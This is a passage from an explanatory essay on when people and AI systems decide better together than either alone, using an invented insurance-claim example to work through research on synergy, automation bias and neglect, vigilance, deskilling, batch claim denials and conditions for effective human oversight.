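These averages cover very different results. In the 2026 analysis, over 90 per cent of the variation comes from real differences between experiments and the rest from sampling error, so some workflows could show synergy even though the average is negative. The comparison is also demanding, because the researchers identify the better performer after seeing the scores. An insurer that doesn't yet know whether its staff or its model is better can't choose between them on that basis.

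### Who is better to begin with

In the 2024 analysis, the combination of people and AI did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, by a $g$ of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by a $g$ of 0.54.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on each. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which is less than the 73 per cent they would have scored by accepting all its answers. The proposed explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong, which is plausible, but the analysis didn't test it.

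The 2026 analysis found more augmentation where the AI outperformed people. The hotel reviews show how this can be consistent with the earlier result. People gained 14 percentage points on the reviews, compared with nine on the birds, because they had more to gain from following the AI. But they didn't follow it often enough to match its performance.

### Dividing the work

In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. For most of the decision tasks, this meant that both did the whole task. They could instead do different parts. At the insurer, the model could search the file for anything relevant to the patient's home, and the nurse could phone the ward about what it found. The model would not recommend payment or denial.

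Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that experiments with some division of labour showed more augmentation ($p = 0.005$) and did better on the measure of synergy ($p = 0.031$), though the latter could reflect a smaller shortfall rather than actual synergy. In 2024, only three experiments had assigned separate sub-tasks in advance. Their average was 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

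This finding is worth testing in more experiments, but it is only a weak reason to redesign a workflow. The analysis tested many features one at a time and didn't correct for the number of tests, so chance alone could have produced some of the smaller $p$-values. Tasks that divide neatly may also be easier for people and AI to do well together for other reasons. Such findings can also be unstable. AI explanations were associated with more augmentation in 2026, but had made no significant difference in 2024.

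The 2026 analysis also used AI agents to search for papers, screen them, read them and extract the numbers. At each of three steps, the researchers checked 30 papers themselves and had a model from a different company check 30. That model agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions about abstracts and 83 per cent of those about full papers, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. These results are reassuring, but the checks were small and two models may miss the same errors.

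The synergy result is still negative when eight experiments with unusual results are removed, though it shrinks from −0.35 to −0.20. The augmentation result may be overstated, because smaller experiments reported larger benefits, which can happen when small studies that find little benefit go unpublished.

### Eight ways a case can go

The insurer can't tell from an average which cases its staff improve and which they make worse. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) provides a way to count them. For each yes-or-no case, the insurer would record whether the person was right before seeing the AI's answer, whether the AI was right, and whether the final decision was right. The codes below give these three results in that order, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

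| Code | Person | AI | Final decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Right | Right | Right | Everyone was right |
| 110 | Right | Right | Wrong | The decision abandoned a shared right answer |
| 101 | Right | Wrong | Right | The decision rightly followed the person |
| 100 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | The decision wrongly followed the AI |
| 011 | Wrong | Right | Right | The decision rightly followed the AI |
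| 010 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | The decision wrongly followed the person |
| 001 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | The decision abandoned a shared wrong answer |
| 000 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Everyone was wrong |

If a nurse reads page nine and rightly concludes that the insurer should pay, but the insurer follows the model and denies the claim, the code is 100.

Two conditions concern the cases where the person and the AI disagree. Human correction holds if the person is right more often than wrong when the final decision follows the person, so code 101 must be more common than 010. Algorithmic correction holds if the AI is right more often than wrong when the final decision follows the AI, so code 011 must be more common than 100.

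Campagner and colleagues prove that if the final decision never changes an answer on which the person and the AI agree, there is synergy exactly when both corrections hold. The proof is short. Compare the final decision with the AI's answer. They can differ only when the decision follows the person against the AI. Each 101 case is then one that the AI alone would have got wrong, and each 010 case is one that it would have got right. So

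$$\text{final accuracy} - \text{AI accuracy} = P(101) - P(010).$$

By the same reasoning, comparing the final decision with the person's first answer gives

$$\text{final accuracy} - \text{person's accuracy} = P(011) - P(100).$$

Synergy means that both differences are positive, and that is just what the two corrections require.

Neither formula requires the person or the AI to be highly accurate. The result depends on how the workflow resolves their disagreements. If the AI is the more accurate of the two, human correction alone is enough, because a combination that beats the AI also beats the person.

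In the invented example of 1,000 claims a day, human review improved decisions when reviewers checked only the 200 least certain claims. When they hurried through all 1,000, they overturned more correct recommendations than wrong ones.

People do sometimes change an answer that the AI has just agreed with, perhaps because they look at the case again. Campagner and colleagues therefore give a general version, which subtracts the same amount from each difference:

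$$P(110) - P(001).$$

This is the net loss from abandoning shared answers. If most of the answers people abandon are wrong, the loss is negative and so adds to accuracy.

### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues applied the count to seven sets of clinical data. In each study, clinicians gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last column shows how often clinicians rightly kept their first answer over the AI's, followed by how often they wrongly did so.

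| Study | Clinician alone | AI alone | Together | Rightly / wrongly followed the clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 202 / 238 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 71 / 102 |
| Spinal X-rays | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 45 / 9 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 410 / 649 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 336 / 350 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 494 / 345 |
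| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 954 / 251 |

Three of the seven show synergy: the spinal X-ray, ulcerative colitis and colorectal studies. In the other four, clinicians did better with the AI than without it but worse than the AI alone.

In the colorectal study, when the endoscopist and the AI disagreed, keeping the endoscopist's answer was right 954 times and wrong 251 times, a net gain of 703 right decisions over the AI alone. The endoscopists also changed some answers they had shared with the AI, abandoning 245 wrong ones and 173 right ones, which added another 72. Together these gains made 775 more of the 10,580 decisions right, raising accuracy from 0.73 for the AI alone to 0.80. The net gain over the endoscopists' own first answers was smaller, at 359. They switched to the AI's answer rightly 827 times and wrongly 540 times, a net gain of 287, and the same 72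 made up the rest.

When the radiologists in the knee study disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times. When they had first agreed with the AI, they changed 11 right answers and one wrong one. Over 1,548 decisions, they were right 46 fewer times than the AI alone, but 15 more times than in their own first answers.

### The dominance trap

In all four studies without synergy, the AI alone was more accurate than the clinicians alone. In the three with synergy, the clinicians were at least slightly more accurate. Campagner and colleagues call this the "dominance trap". They suggest that when an AI is much stronger than the people using it, people may rely on it too much and stop making the corrections that would have made the combination better than the AI alone.

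The counts don't fit that explanation very well, because these clinicians lost accuracy mostly by keeping their own wrong answers. In the knee study, the radiologists switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one only 21 times, but 238 times they kept a wrong answer when the AI was right. The other three studies without synergy show the same imbalance.

Much of the trap would exist even if no one gave in to the AI, because a more accurate AI is right in most disagreements. In the knee study, the AI was right in 284 of them and the radiologist in 223. A radiologist who held firm equally often when right and when wrong would therefore be wrong in most of the cases where they overruled the AI. To achieve human correction, the radiologists had to hold firm much more readily when they were right, but they kept 91 per cent of their right answers and 84 per cent of their wrong ones. The endoscopists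 in the colorectal study kept 64 per cent of their right answers and 23 per cent of their wrong ones.

So the radiologists needed to recognise when their own judgment was better than the AI's, and encouraging them to overrule it more often wouldn't have helped. Why people so often can't recognise this is a harder question, which belongs to the psychology of how people check machines.

The theorem is true by arithmetic, so the seven studies illustrate it rather than test it. Five of them used a simulated AI, and the same group of 274 clinicians took part in three of the endoscopy studies. The theorem covers only one person and one AI. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that when a model, a nurse and a physician all contribute, the result can depend on who goes first and how the workflow combines their answers.

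### An AI that signals its own doubts

An AI can make it easier to recognise when to overrule it by being less confident about the answers it is more likely to get wrong. Suppose a nurse who reviews insurance claims is right on 70 per cent of claims of every kind, and the insurer can give her one of two models. The first is right on 80 of every 100 claims but is equally confident about all of them, so she does best to accept all its answers and gets 80 right. The second is right on only 75, but it is confident about 70 claims, of which it gets 65 right, and unsure about the other 30, of which it gets 10 right. If she accepts its confident answers and decides the other 30 claims herself, she gets $65 + 0.7 \times 30 = 86$ right.

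Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this ability to separate right answers from wrong ones metacognitive sensitivity, and derive the conditions under which an AI with more of it helps people more than a more accurate AI does. They also had 110 people judge which colour of dot was most common in a short animation, using advice from AIs that varied in accuracy and sensitivity. People decided better when the AI's confidence was more informative. The same arithmetic applies to insurance claims, though the task is very different. If the nurse's own accuracy were no better than chance, the advantage would disappear, because she would have nothing to add when the model was unsure.

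### Errors that fall on different cases

A person can correct an AI only on cases that the AI gets wrong and the person gets right. Adding people to a workflow therefore helps less the more their mistakes overlap with the AI's.

Take three assessors who each get 80 per cent of claims right and settle claims by majority vote. If their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

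$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.$$

If the three assessors err independently, the insurer gets 89.6 per cent of its claims right by following the majority. If they always err together, it gets 80 per cent right, no more than one assessor would. The best case is that no two assessors ever err on the same claim, because the majority is then always right.

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, found that physicians and language models make rather different errors. They used ranked lists of diagnoses from physicians and five models of the GPT-4 generation for more than 2,000 written medical cases. They pooled the lists with a formula that gave more weight to better sources and to diagnoses near the top. Combining one physician's list with one model's did better than either alone, even though most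 of the models were better than the average physician.

The models failed to list the right diagnosis in 34 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the model. In roughly a third of those cases, an individual physician had listed it. Two models that were both wrong were more likely to give the same wrong answer than a physician and a model that were both wrong. The right diagnosis therefore tended to get votes from both physicians and models, while votes for wrong diagnoses were spread across different answers.

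This is synergy, but the physicians never saw the models' answers, and a formula combined those answers with the physicians' own. The models are also old, and newer ones may make fewer errors for physicians to correct.

### When people read the AI's answer first

Suppose the model is one of the three assessors, and the nurse and the physician read its answer before forming their own. Each of them adopts the model's answer on half of all claims and works out their own answer, as before, on the other half. The nurse and the physician choose independently of each other which claims to adopt it on.

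When the model is right, each person is now right 90 per cent of the time, and the majority fails only if both are wrong, which happens 1 per cent of the time. When the model is wrong, each person is right only 40 per cent of the time. Both must be right to outvote it, which happens 16 per cent of the time. Overall, the majority is right on

$$0.8 \times 0.99 + 0.2 \times 0.16 = 0.824$$

of the claims. Most of the benefit of having three assessors has gone. Yet each person is still right 80 per cent of the time, so the insurer wouldn't notice anything by checking their accuracy one by one.

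It is plausible that people move about halfway from their own answer to the AI's. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that people's final estimates gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own earlier one, and more weight under time pressure. A summary can do more damage than a recommendation, because a nurse who reads only the summary can't recover what it leaves out by thinking harder.

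People can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose the nurse and the model both rely on the same mobility test, which raises the chance that the patient will manage at home from 50 to 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1. If the nurse treats the model's estimate as separate evidence, she multiplies her own odds of 4 to 1 by the model's and gets 16 to 1, or 94 per cent, when the right answer is still 80 per cent. If the insurer denies claims only when it is at least 90 per cent sure that the patient will manage, she will deny this one by mistake.

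*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this error mathematically. In the model, the benefit of the AI's advice is the value of what it adds to the person's knowledge, minus the loss from using the advice badly. If the AI draws on mostly different evidence, even people who double-count benefit from its advice. With a moderate overlap, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, and only a stronger one improves them. With a large overlap, it is always best to use either the person alone or the AI alone. These results assume that people don't learn to allow for the overlap.

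Asking people to answer first may not be a full remedy, because the AI can lose its independence too. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a randomised trial in which 70 physicians worked on diagnostic cases with a customised GPT-4. In one group, the AI gave its opinion first. In the other, the physicians answered first and then gave the AI both the case and their answers. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answer.

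The AI apparently didn't form its list of diagnoses independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the AI had seen them, and 3 per cent when it hadn't. Physicians scored 75 per cent without AI, 85 per cent when it went first and 82 per cent when it went second. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance. The AI alone had the highest average, at 87 per cent, but it wasn't clearly better than the physicians who used it. The trial therefore found augmentation but no synergy, and it doesn't show how well the physicians would have done with an AI that answered independently. An insurer that wants independent opinions from a nurse and a model has to hide each one's answer from the other.

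### What accuracy leaves out

A workflow can achieve synergy and still perform badly. If a person is right 40 per cent of the time, an AI 45 per cent and the two together 50 per cent, the combination does better than either alone, but half of its decisions are wrong. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) adds that an average gain can hide losses for particular groups of patients and does not account for the extra time and effort needed to achieve it. The paper proposes treating past synergy as one piece of evidence, among others, that a workflow is reliable.

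They also point out that measuring synergy requires knowing the right answers, which usually become available only afterwards, if at all. For some insurance claims, they never do. If the woman with the broken hip goes home and recovers, the denial did her no harm, but the insurer may still have taken an unreasonable risk. The risk may also have been reasonable even if she falls. How much risk is reasonable depends on what the insurer owes her, and people who know all the facts can disagree about that.

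When a question has no right answer fixed in advance, researchers can ask experts to grade the responses. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, only the final diagnosis had one, and physicians graded everything else by their own opinion. The graders' scores agreed closely, so this was a sensible way to grade diagnostic reasoning. But "accuracy" then partly means agreement with the graders, and it has no clear meaning where good graders would disagree.

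Experiments also tend to exclude such cases from the start. Zöller and colleagues took their medical cases from a platform whose editors confirm that each case contains enough information to support the correct diagnosis. That is reasonable for a test of diagnosis, but it leaves participants with much less need to notice that something is missing or that the question is wrong. Similarly, if the insurer scored its workflow on whether it chose correctly between paying for a facility and denying the claim, a nurse who proposed a visiting nurse instead would get no credit.

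## Why do people placed in a workflow often add no judgment?

Even if the insurer gives the nurse the whole file on the hip claim and the authority to override the model, she may still let the denial through. She might trust the model too readily, look only for evidence that supports its recommendation, or be too tired by four o'clock to take in page nine. After years of approving recommendations, she might no longer know how to assess a claim without one. Or the insurer may allow her only one minute for a file that takes ten to read. Training might help with some of these problems, but it won't give her enough time to read the file.

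### Accepting a wrong answer

Automation bias arises partly because accepting a recommendation takes less effort than checking it. A nurse reviewing insurance claims knows that the model is usually right and that checking it takes several minutes, so she treats its recommendation as a reason to stop looking. She may then deny a claim because the model recommends it, even though the file contradicts it, or never turn to page nine of the file because the model didn't flag it.

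Anchoring can have a similar effect on someone who distrusts the model. People who start from a number they have just seen tend to adjust it too little. If the model gives the patient an 85 per cent chance of recovering at home, the nurse might lower this to 75 because of the sick husband, even though she would have said 50 if she had read the physiotherapist's note first.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, alongside their usual references. Half of the physicians were given the model's recommendations unaltered, and the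 other half were given recommendations with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases.

Physicians given the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the planted errors scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the other three. Only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on physicians who read the bad advice may have been larger.

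Qazi and colleagues conclude that the errors made physicians perform worse by inducing automation bias. The trial is good evidence that training doesn't make physicians immune to bad advice, but it can't show how much of the gap is due to bias, because it had no group without AI. Even a physician who spotted and ignored every planted error would have missed the help that the other group got from correct advice. That help can be large, as it was in the trial by Everett and colleagues.

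### Checking that makes people surer

A reviewer who takes the time to investigate a wrong answer may still accept it. People tend to look for evidence that fits what they already believe and to discount the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. A nurse who has just read "recommend denial" may search the file for signs that the patient can manage at home, and most files contain some.

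In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people checking answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4. They told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always. In one of the two studies, participants read a long answer and then researched its claims online. Afterward they were more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong. This happened whether they worked without guidance or had the model's own advice on how to check it.

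The other study recruited 192 people online and gave them questions that were hard for anyone without specialist knowledge. The model got 75 per cent of them right. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. This made them more accurate on questions the model had got wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more hopeful 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a language model had done better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants were less likely to be right if they had more than one exchange with the model. People may simply have talked longer about harder questions, so this doesn't show that longer conversations misled them. But it suggests that people did better with the model simply because they gave their own answer when they knew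 it and otherwise accepted the model's.

On this explanation, the people contributed facts that the model lacked, and they didn't need to be good at telling a sound argument from a bad one. The nurse has this advantage if she phones the ward and learns that the husband has pneumonia. If she only rereads the file the model was given, she has to find the flaw in the model's reasoning, which is harder. Her advantage will also shrink as more of what she knows becomes available to models.

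### Giving the AI too little weight

People also make the opposite mistake. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. (Nikhil Agarwal is not the Ajay Agrawal who wrote about prediction and judgment.) They read them with and without the patient's clinical history, and with and without an AI's estimate of the probability of each condition. The AI, which was given only the X-ray, was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists.

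The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's when they saw it, but they became no more accurate on average. Clinical history did make them more accurate, so they had useful information that the AI lacked. The researchers calculated that the best combination of the AI's estimates and the radiologists' own would have done better than the AI alone.

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source. Let $q$ be a radiologist's probability that a condition is present before seeing the AI's estimate, and $p$ the probability afterwards. Their model is roughly

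$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,E + d\,\log\frac{q}{1-q},$$

where $E$ is the strength of the AI's evidence, measured as the logarithm of the factor by which it multiplies the odds. Someone who combined the two sources correctly would have $b = d = 1$, with $E$ counting only what the AI adds to what they already know. Automation bias, as Agarwal and colleagues define it, means that $b$ is greater than $d$. They found the reverse, with $b = 0.26$ and $d = 0.88$, and call this automation neglect.

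Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 4. The AI has independent evidence that should multiply those odds by 16, to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. With the estimated weights, she ends up at 38 per cent.

If that were her only mistake, seeing the AI's estimate could never make her decisions worse, because her own estimate would move in the right direction but not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues prove this for people who give their own information its proper weight, which these radiologists nearly did. But the radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray. This second mistake can move their estimates in the wrong direction.

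Suppose a condition occurs in 10 per cent of patients. A radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and puts the chance of the condition at 60 per cent, while the AI puts it at 30. Because 30 is higher than 10, she treats the AI's figure as further evidence of disease and, with the estimated weights, raises her own to 67 per cent. But the AI analysed the same X-ray. If it usually gives a figure above 30 when there is such a shadow, its estimate is a reason to lower hers. In the experiment, AI assistance helped when the AI predicted with confidence that a condition was absent and did harm when its prediction was uncertain. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

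Accuracy here means agreement with the average opinion of five chest specialists, because many of these conditions have no definitive test. The AI dates from 2019 and gave only probabilities. Radiologists might give more weight to a newer AI that also gave explanations, whether or not that was justified. The radiologists differed a good deal from one another, and 48 per cent of them improved with the AI's help.

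The finding limits what we can infer from trials that plant errors in an AI's advice. A physician who gives the advice any weight will do worse when it is wrong, even if she gives it much less weight than it usually deserves. To show that people trust an AI too much, a study has to compare the weight they give its advice with the weight the advice deserves. Telling physicians to be more sceptical could help those who overweight the AI, but it would make the average radiologist in this experiment perform worse.

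### Watching for something rare

Reviewing is often dull, and attention declines when little happens. The psychologist Norman Mackworth showed this in the 1940s, after the Royal Air Force asked why radar operators on long watches missed signals. In his test, a pointer moved round a blank dial in equal steps, one each second. Occasionally it took a double step, and the person watching had to press a key. In two-hour sessions, detection fell by around ten percentage points after the first half-hour.

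There is some evidence of a similar decline in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* analyses 1,700 examinations at a Montreal hospital. In 880 of them, doctors used software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The researchers counted how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

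| Place in the doctor's day | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| First three examinations | 49.9% | 39.4% |
| Later examinations | 39.9% | 40.9% |

The AI's advantage was gone by the later examinations. One possible explanation is that doctors had seen so many alerts, many of them false, that they stopped responding to them properly. Ordinary tiredness can't be the whole explanation, because doctors without AI didn't get worse over the day. This was a secondary analysis, and patients with later appointments may have differed in ways it couldn't adjust for.

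People also miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures, a task loosely modelled on screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did, and 30 per cent when 1 per cent did. People who seldom find anything learn to stop searching sooner.

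A careful reviewer would also have a good reason to override less often when errors are rare. Suppose a wrong recommendation is ten times as likely as a right one to make the nurse uneasy. If the model is wrong on 10 per cent of claims, her unease raises the probability of an error from 10 per cent to about 53 per cent. If the model is wrong on 1 per cent, her unease raises the probability from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. The same unease that would justify an override with the weaker model isn't enough with the better one, though it might still justify phoning the ward if she has time.

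This is one way that making an AI more accurate can make its remaining errors harder to catch. The table shows what would happen if the miss rates from the tool search applied to 1,000 claims.

| | Model wrong on 10% | Model wrong on 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 10 |
| Share the reviewer misses | 16% | 30% |
| Errors caught | 84 | 7 |
| Errors that get through | 16 | 3 |

The insurer should still want the better model, because 3 errors get through instead of 16. But each remaining error is almost twice as likely to get past the reviewer, who now reads 1,000 files to catch 7. The remaining errors may also be harder to see, because developers can fix obvious mistakes first, such as a claim that names the wrong hip. More of the errors left will be recommendations that look sensible unless someone reads page nine. If so, the reviewer would miss more than 30 per cent of them.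 An insurer that tested its reviewers when the model was worse could badly overestimate how many errors they catch now.

### Losing the ability to disagree

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the control rooms of industrial plants, described the longer-term problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably. They leave people the parts they couldn't work out how to automate, and ask them to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people lose skills they don't use, so the operator is out of practice when she has to take over and deal with an unusual situation.

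Bainbridge also pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant may do well because they learned the work by hand. Their successors won't have that experience. At the insurer, a nurse who spent ten years deciding claims knows what a doubtful discharge plan looks like, but one who has only checked a model's recommendations may know only what those recommendations usually look like.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on pilots that suggests which skills are most at risk when people rely on automation. Pilots who rely on it largely keep their manual skills but get worse at skills much closer to judgment: keeping track of the situation, working out what has failed and deciding what to do next.

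The best-known medical evidence is also about colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to find growths, then switched it on or off according to the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

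The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. The doctors may have been more rushed, and the study has no data on how long they spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths. The later patients were also slightly younger, though the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age group and sex.

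Examinations *with* AI in the later period found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, also below the earlier 28.4 per cent. If the AI helped at all, something else must have lowered detection in both groups. That could be a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for, but a different mix of patients or a heavier workload would explain it just as well.

Margondai and colleagues add that the average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly, nor did the number of advanced ones, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The objection is fair but perhaps not decisive, because advanced adenomas tend to be larger, and a doctor whose attention had slipped might still see them while missing the small ones.

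The speed of the change also fits a loss of effort better than a loss of skill. The doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced people were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. But it is also unlikely that they forgot how to find adenomas in that time. The researchers themselves suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when it is off.

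van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offer a more favourable interpretation. They distinguish automation bias, which is a failure on a particular case, from "skill reallocation", in which people practise one part of the job less because a tool does it and give more attention to other parts. This becomes unsafe, they argue, if the institution doesn't preserve the skills it will need when the tool is missing or wrong. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two of his coauthors called their study hypothesis-generating and said that trials must now establish whether the effect is genuine.

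A prospective trial gave a different result for less experienced doctors. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The seven inexperienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 per cent of examinations before they had AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent afterwards. After adjustment, the rates before and after AI use did not differ significantly, so the AI helped these doctors while they had it but had no clear lasting effect on how often they found growths.

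Loss of skill is plausible, and Bainbridge's reasoning for it is strong, but we can't infer much from a few months of colonoscopy data about a nurse who has checked recommendations for ten years. There is better evidence that people pay less attention when they expect a machine to help.

### 1.2 seconds a claim

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by the news organisation ProPublica, describes a workflow at a large American health insurer that, unlike the earlier examples, seemed to give the person no chance to look at the case. Cigna used software called PxDx to compare the procedure on a claim with the diagnosis. If the pair wasn't on the company's list of acceptable matches, the software flagged the claim, and a company doctor could sign off on many denials at once without opening the patients' files. According to internal records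 that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. Nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors' expertise and their attitude to the software hardly matter.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx is simple sorting technology, not AI, and matches codes to speed up payment for routine procedures. It also said the review never denies anyone care because it takes place after treatment, though a patient whose claim fails may still have to pay the bill. Part of this reply is reasonable. If a claim has the wrong code and a list settles which codes match, there may be little left to judge, and 1.2 seconds could be enough, but then the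 doctor's signature adds nothing to the list. Claims that do need a doctor's judgment take longer than 1.2 seconds to review.

In July 2023, patients filed a proposed class action against Cigna in a federal court in California. They argued that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director, and that a batch signature was not such a decision. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of the claims and let others go ahead. The judge was ruling on whether the complaint made out a legal case, and did not decide what Cigna's doctors had done.

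### The person or the job?

If the insurer finds that its nurse never overrides the model, it could ask whether a better nurse would do any better in the same job. At 1.2 seconds a claim, she wouldn't, so the job is the problem. It could also ask whether the same nurse would do better with more time and a good reason to use it. If not, the problem is how she thinks about the model's output.

Hurry and poor incentives don't seem to explain why the radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues gave the AI's estimates the wrong weight. The experiment had no explicit time limit, and the radiologists spent an average of 2.8 minutes on each patient. The researchers randomly offered some of them a $120 bonus for accurate estimates, but it made no significant difference to the effect of the AI. The physicians in the trial with planted errors also had reasonable time, an average of 12.5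 minutes for each case.

In most workplaces, the job makes the person's weaknesses worse. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that where time is short and managers set productivity targets, relying on the machine becomes rational for the people who work there. A simple calculation shows why. Let $p$ be the chance that a recommendation is wrong and $r$ the chance that the nurse finds the error if she checks properly. If finding one is worth $B$ to her and a check costs her $c$, then checking pays only if

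$$p \times r \times B > c.$$

Suppose the nurse takes 4.2 minutes to check a claim properly and finds 60 per cent of errors. If the model is wrong on 5 per cent of claims, she finds one error for every 33 checks, or about 2 hours and 20 minutes of work. If the model improves until it is wrong on 0.5 per cent, each error takes her more than 23 hours to find. A correct decision matters as much to each patient as before, but the nurse has to do ten times as much work for each patient she helps. If her manager counts only the claims she completes, $B$ may be close to zero from the start. If an override also means filling in an extra form and explaining herself to the physician, $B$ could be negative. People who approve an AI agent's actions one after another face the same calculation.

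Declining attention and the tendency to miss rare errors come from both the person and the design of her job. The nurse can't keep up her attention indefinitely by trying harder, and she didn't choose to spend eight hours a day looking for one error in every 200 claims. The policy team or her manager made that choice, perhaps without knowing how it would affect her performance. Replacing her would not help, since the next nurse would have the same limits.

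These choices can also look successful for a long time. Spatola reports from his own research that people whose AI gave them direct answers relied on it more over time, and were then less able to notice even obvious errors. If the insurer counts the claims its staff complete each day, the count will rise as staff stop reading the files.

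## What must hold for a person in the workflow to supply judgment?

An insurer that wants its nurse to contribute more than a signature needs to know what she lacks. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a short list. They take the main purpose of human oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person who oversees an AI system is effective if and only if she has four things:

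- **Causal power.** She can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about her situation, including what might go wrong and what she could do about it.
- **Self-control.** She can choose any course of action open to her and follow through with it.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk, and takes proper account of other people's interests as she does so.

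On this account, someone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, and if she also has fitting intentions, she is effective. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the job.

### One condition missing

Suppose the model recommends denying the hip claim, and the nurse meets every condition except one.

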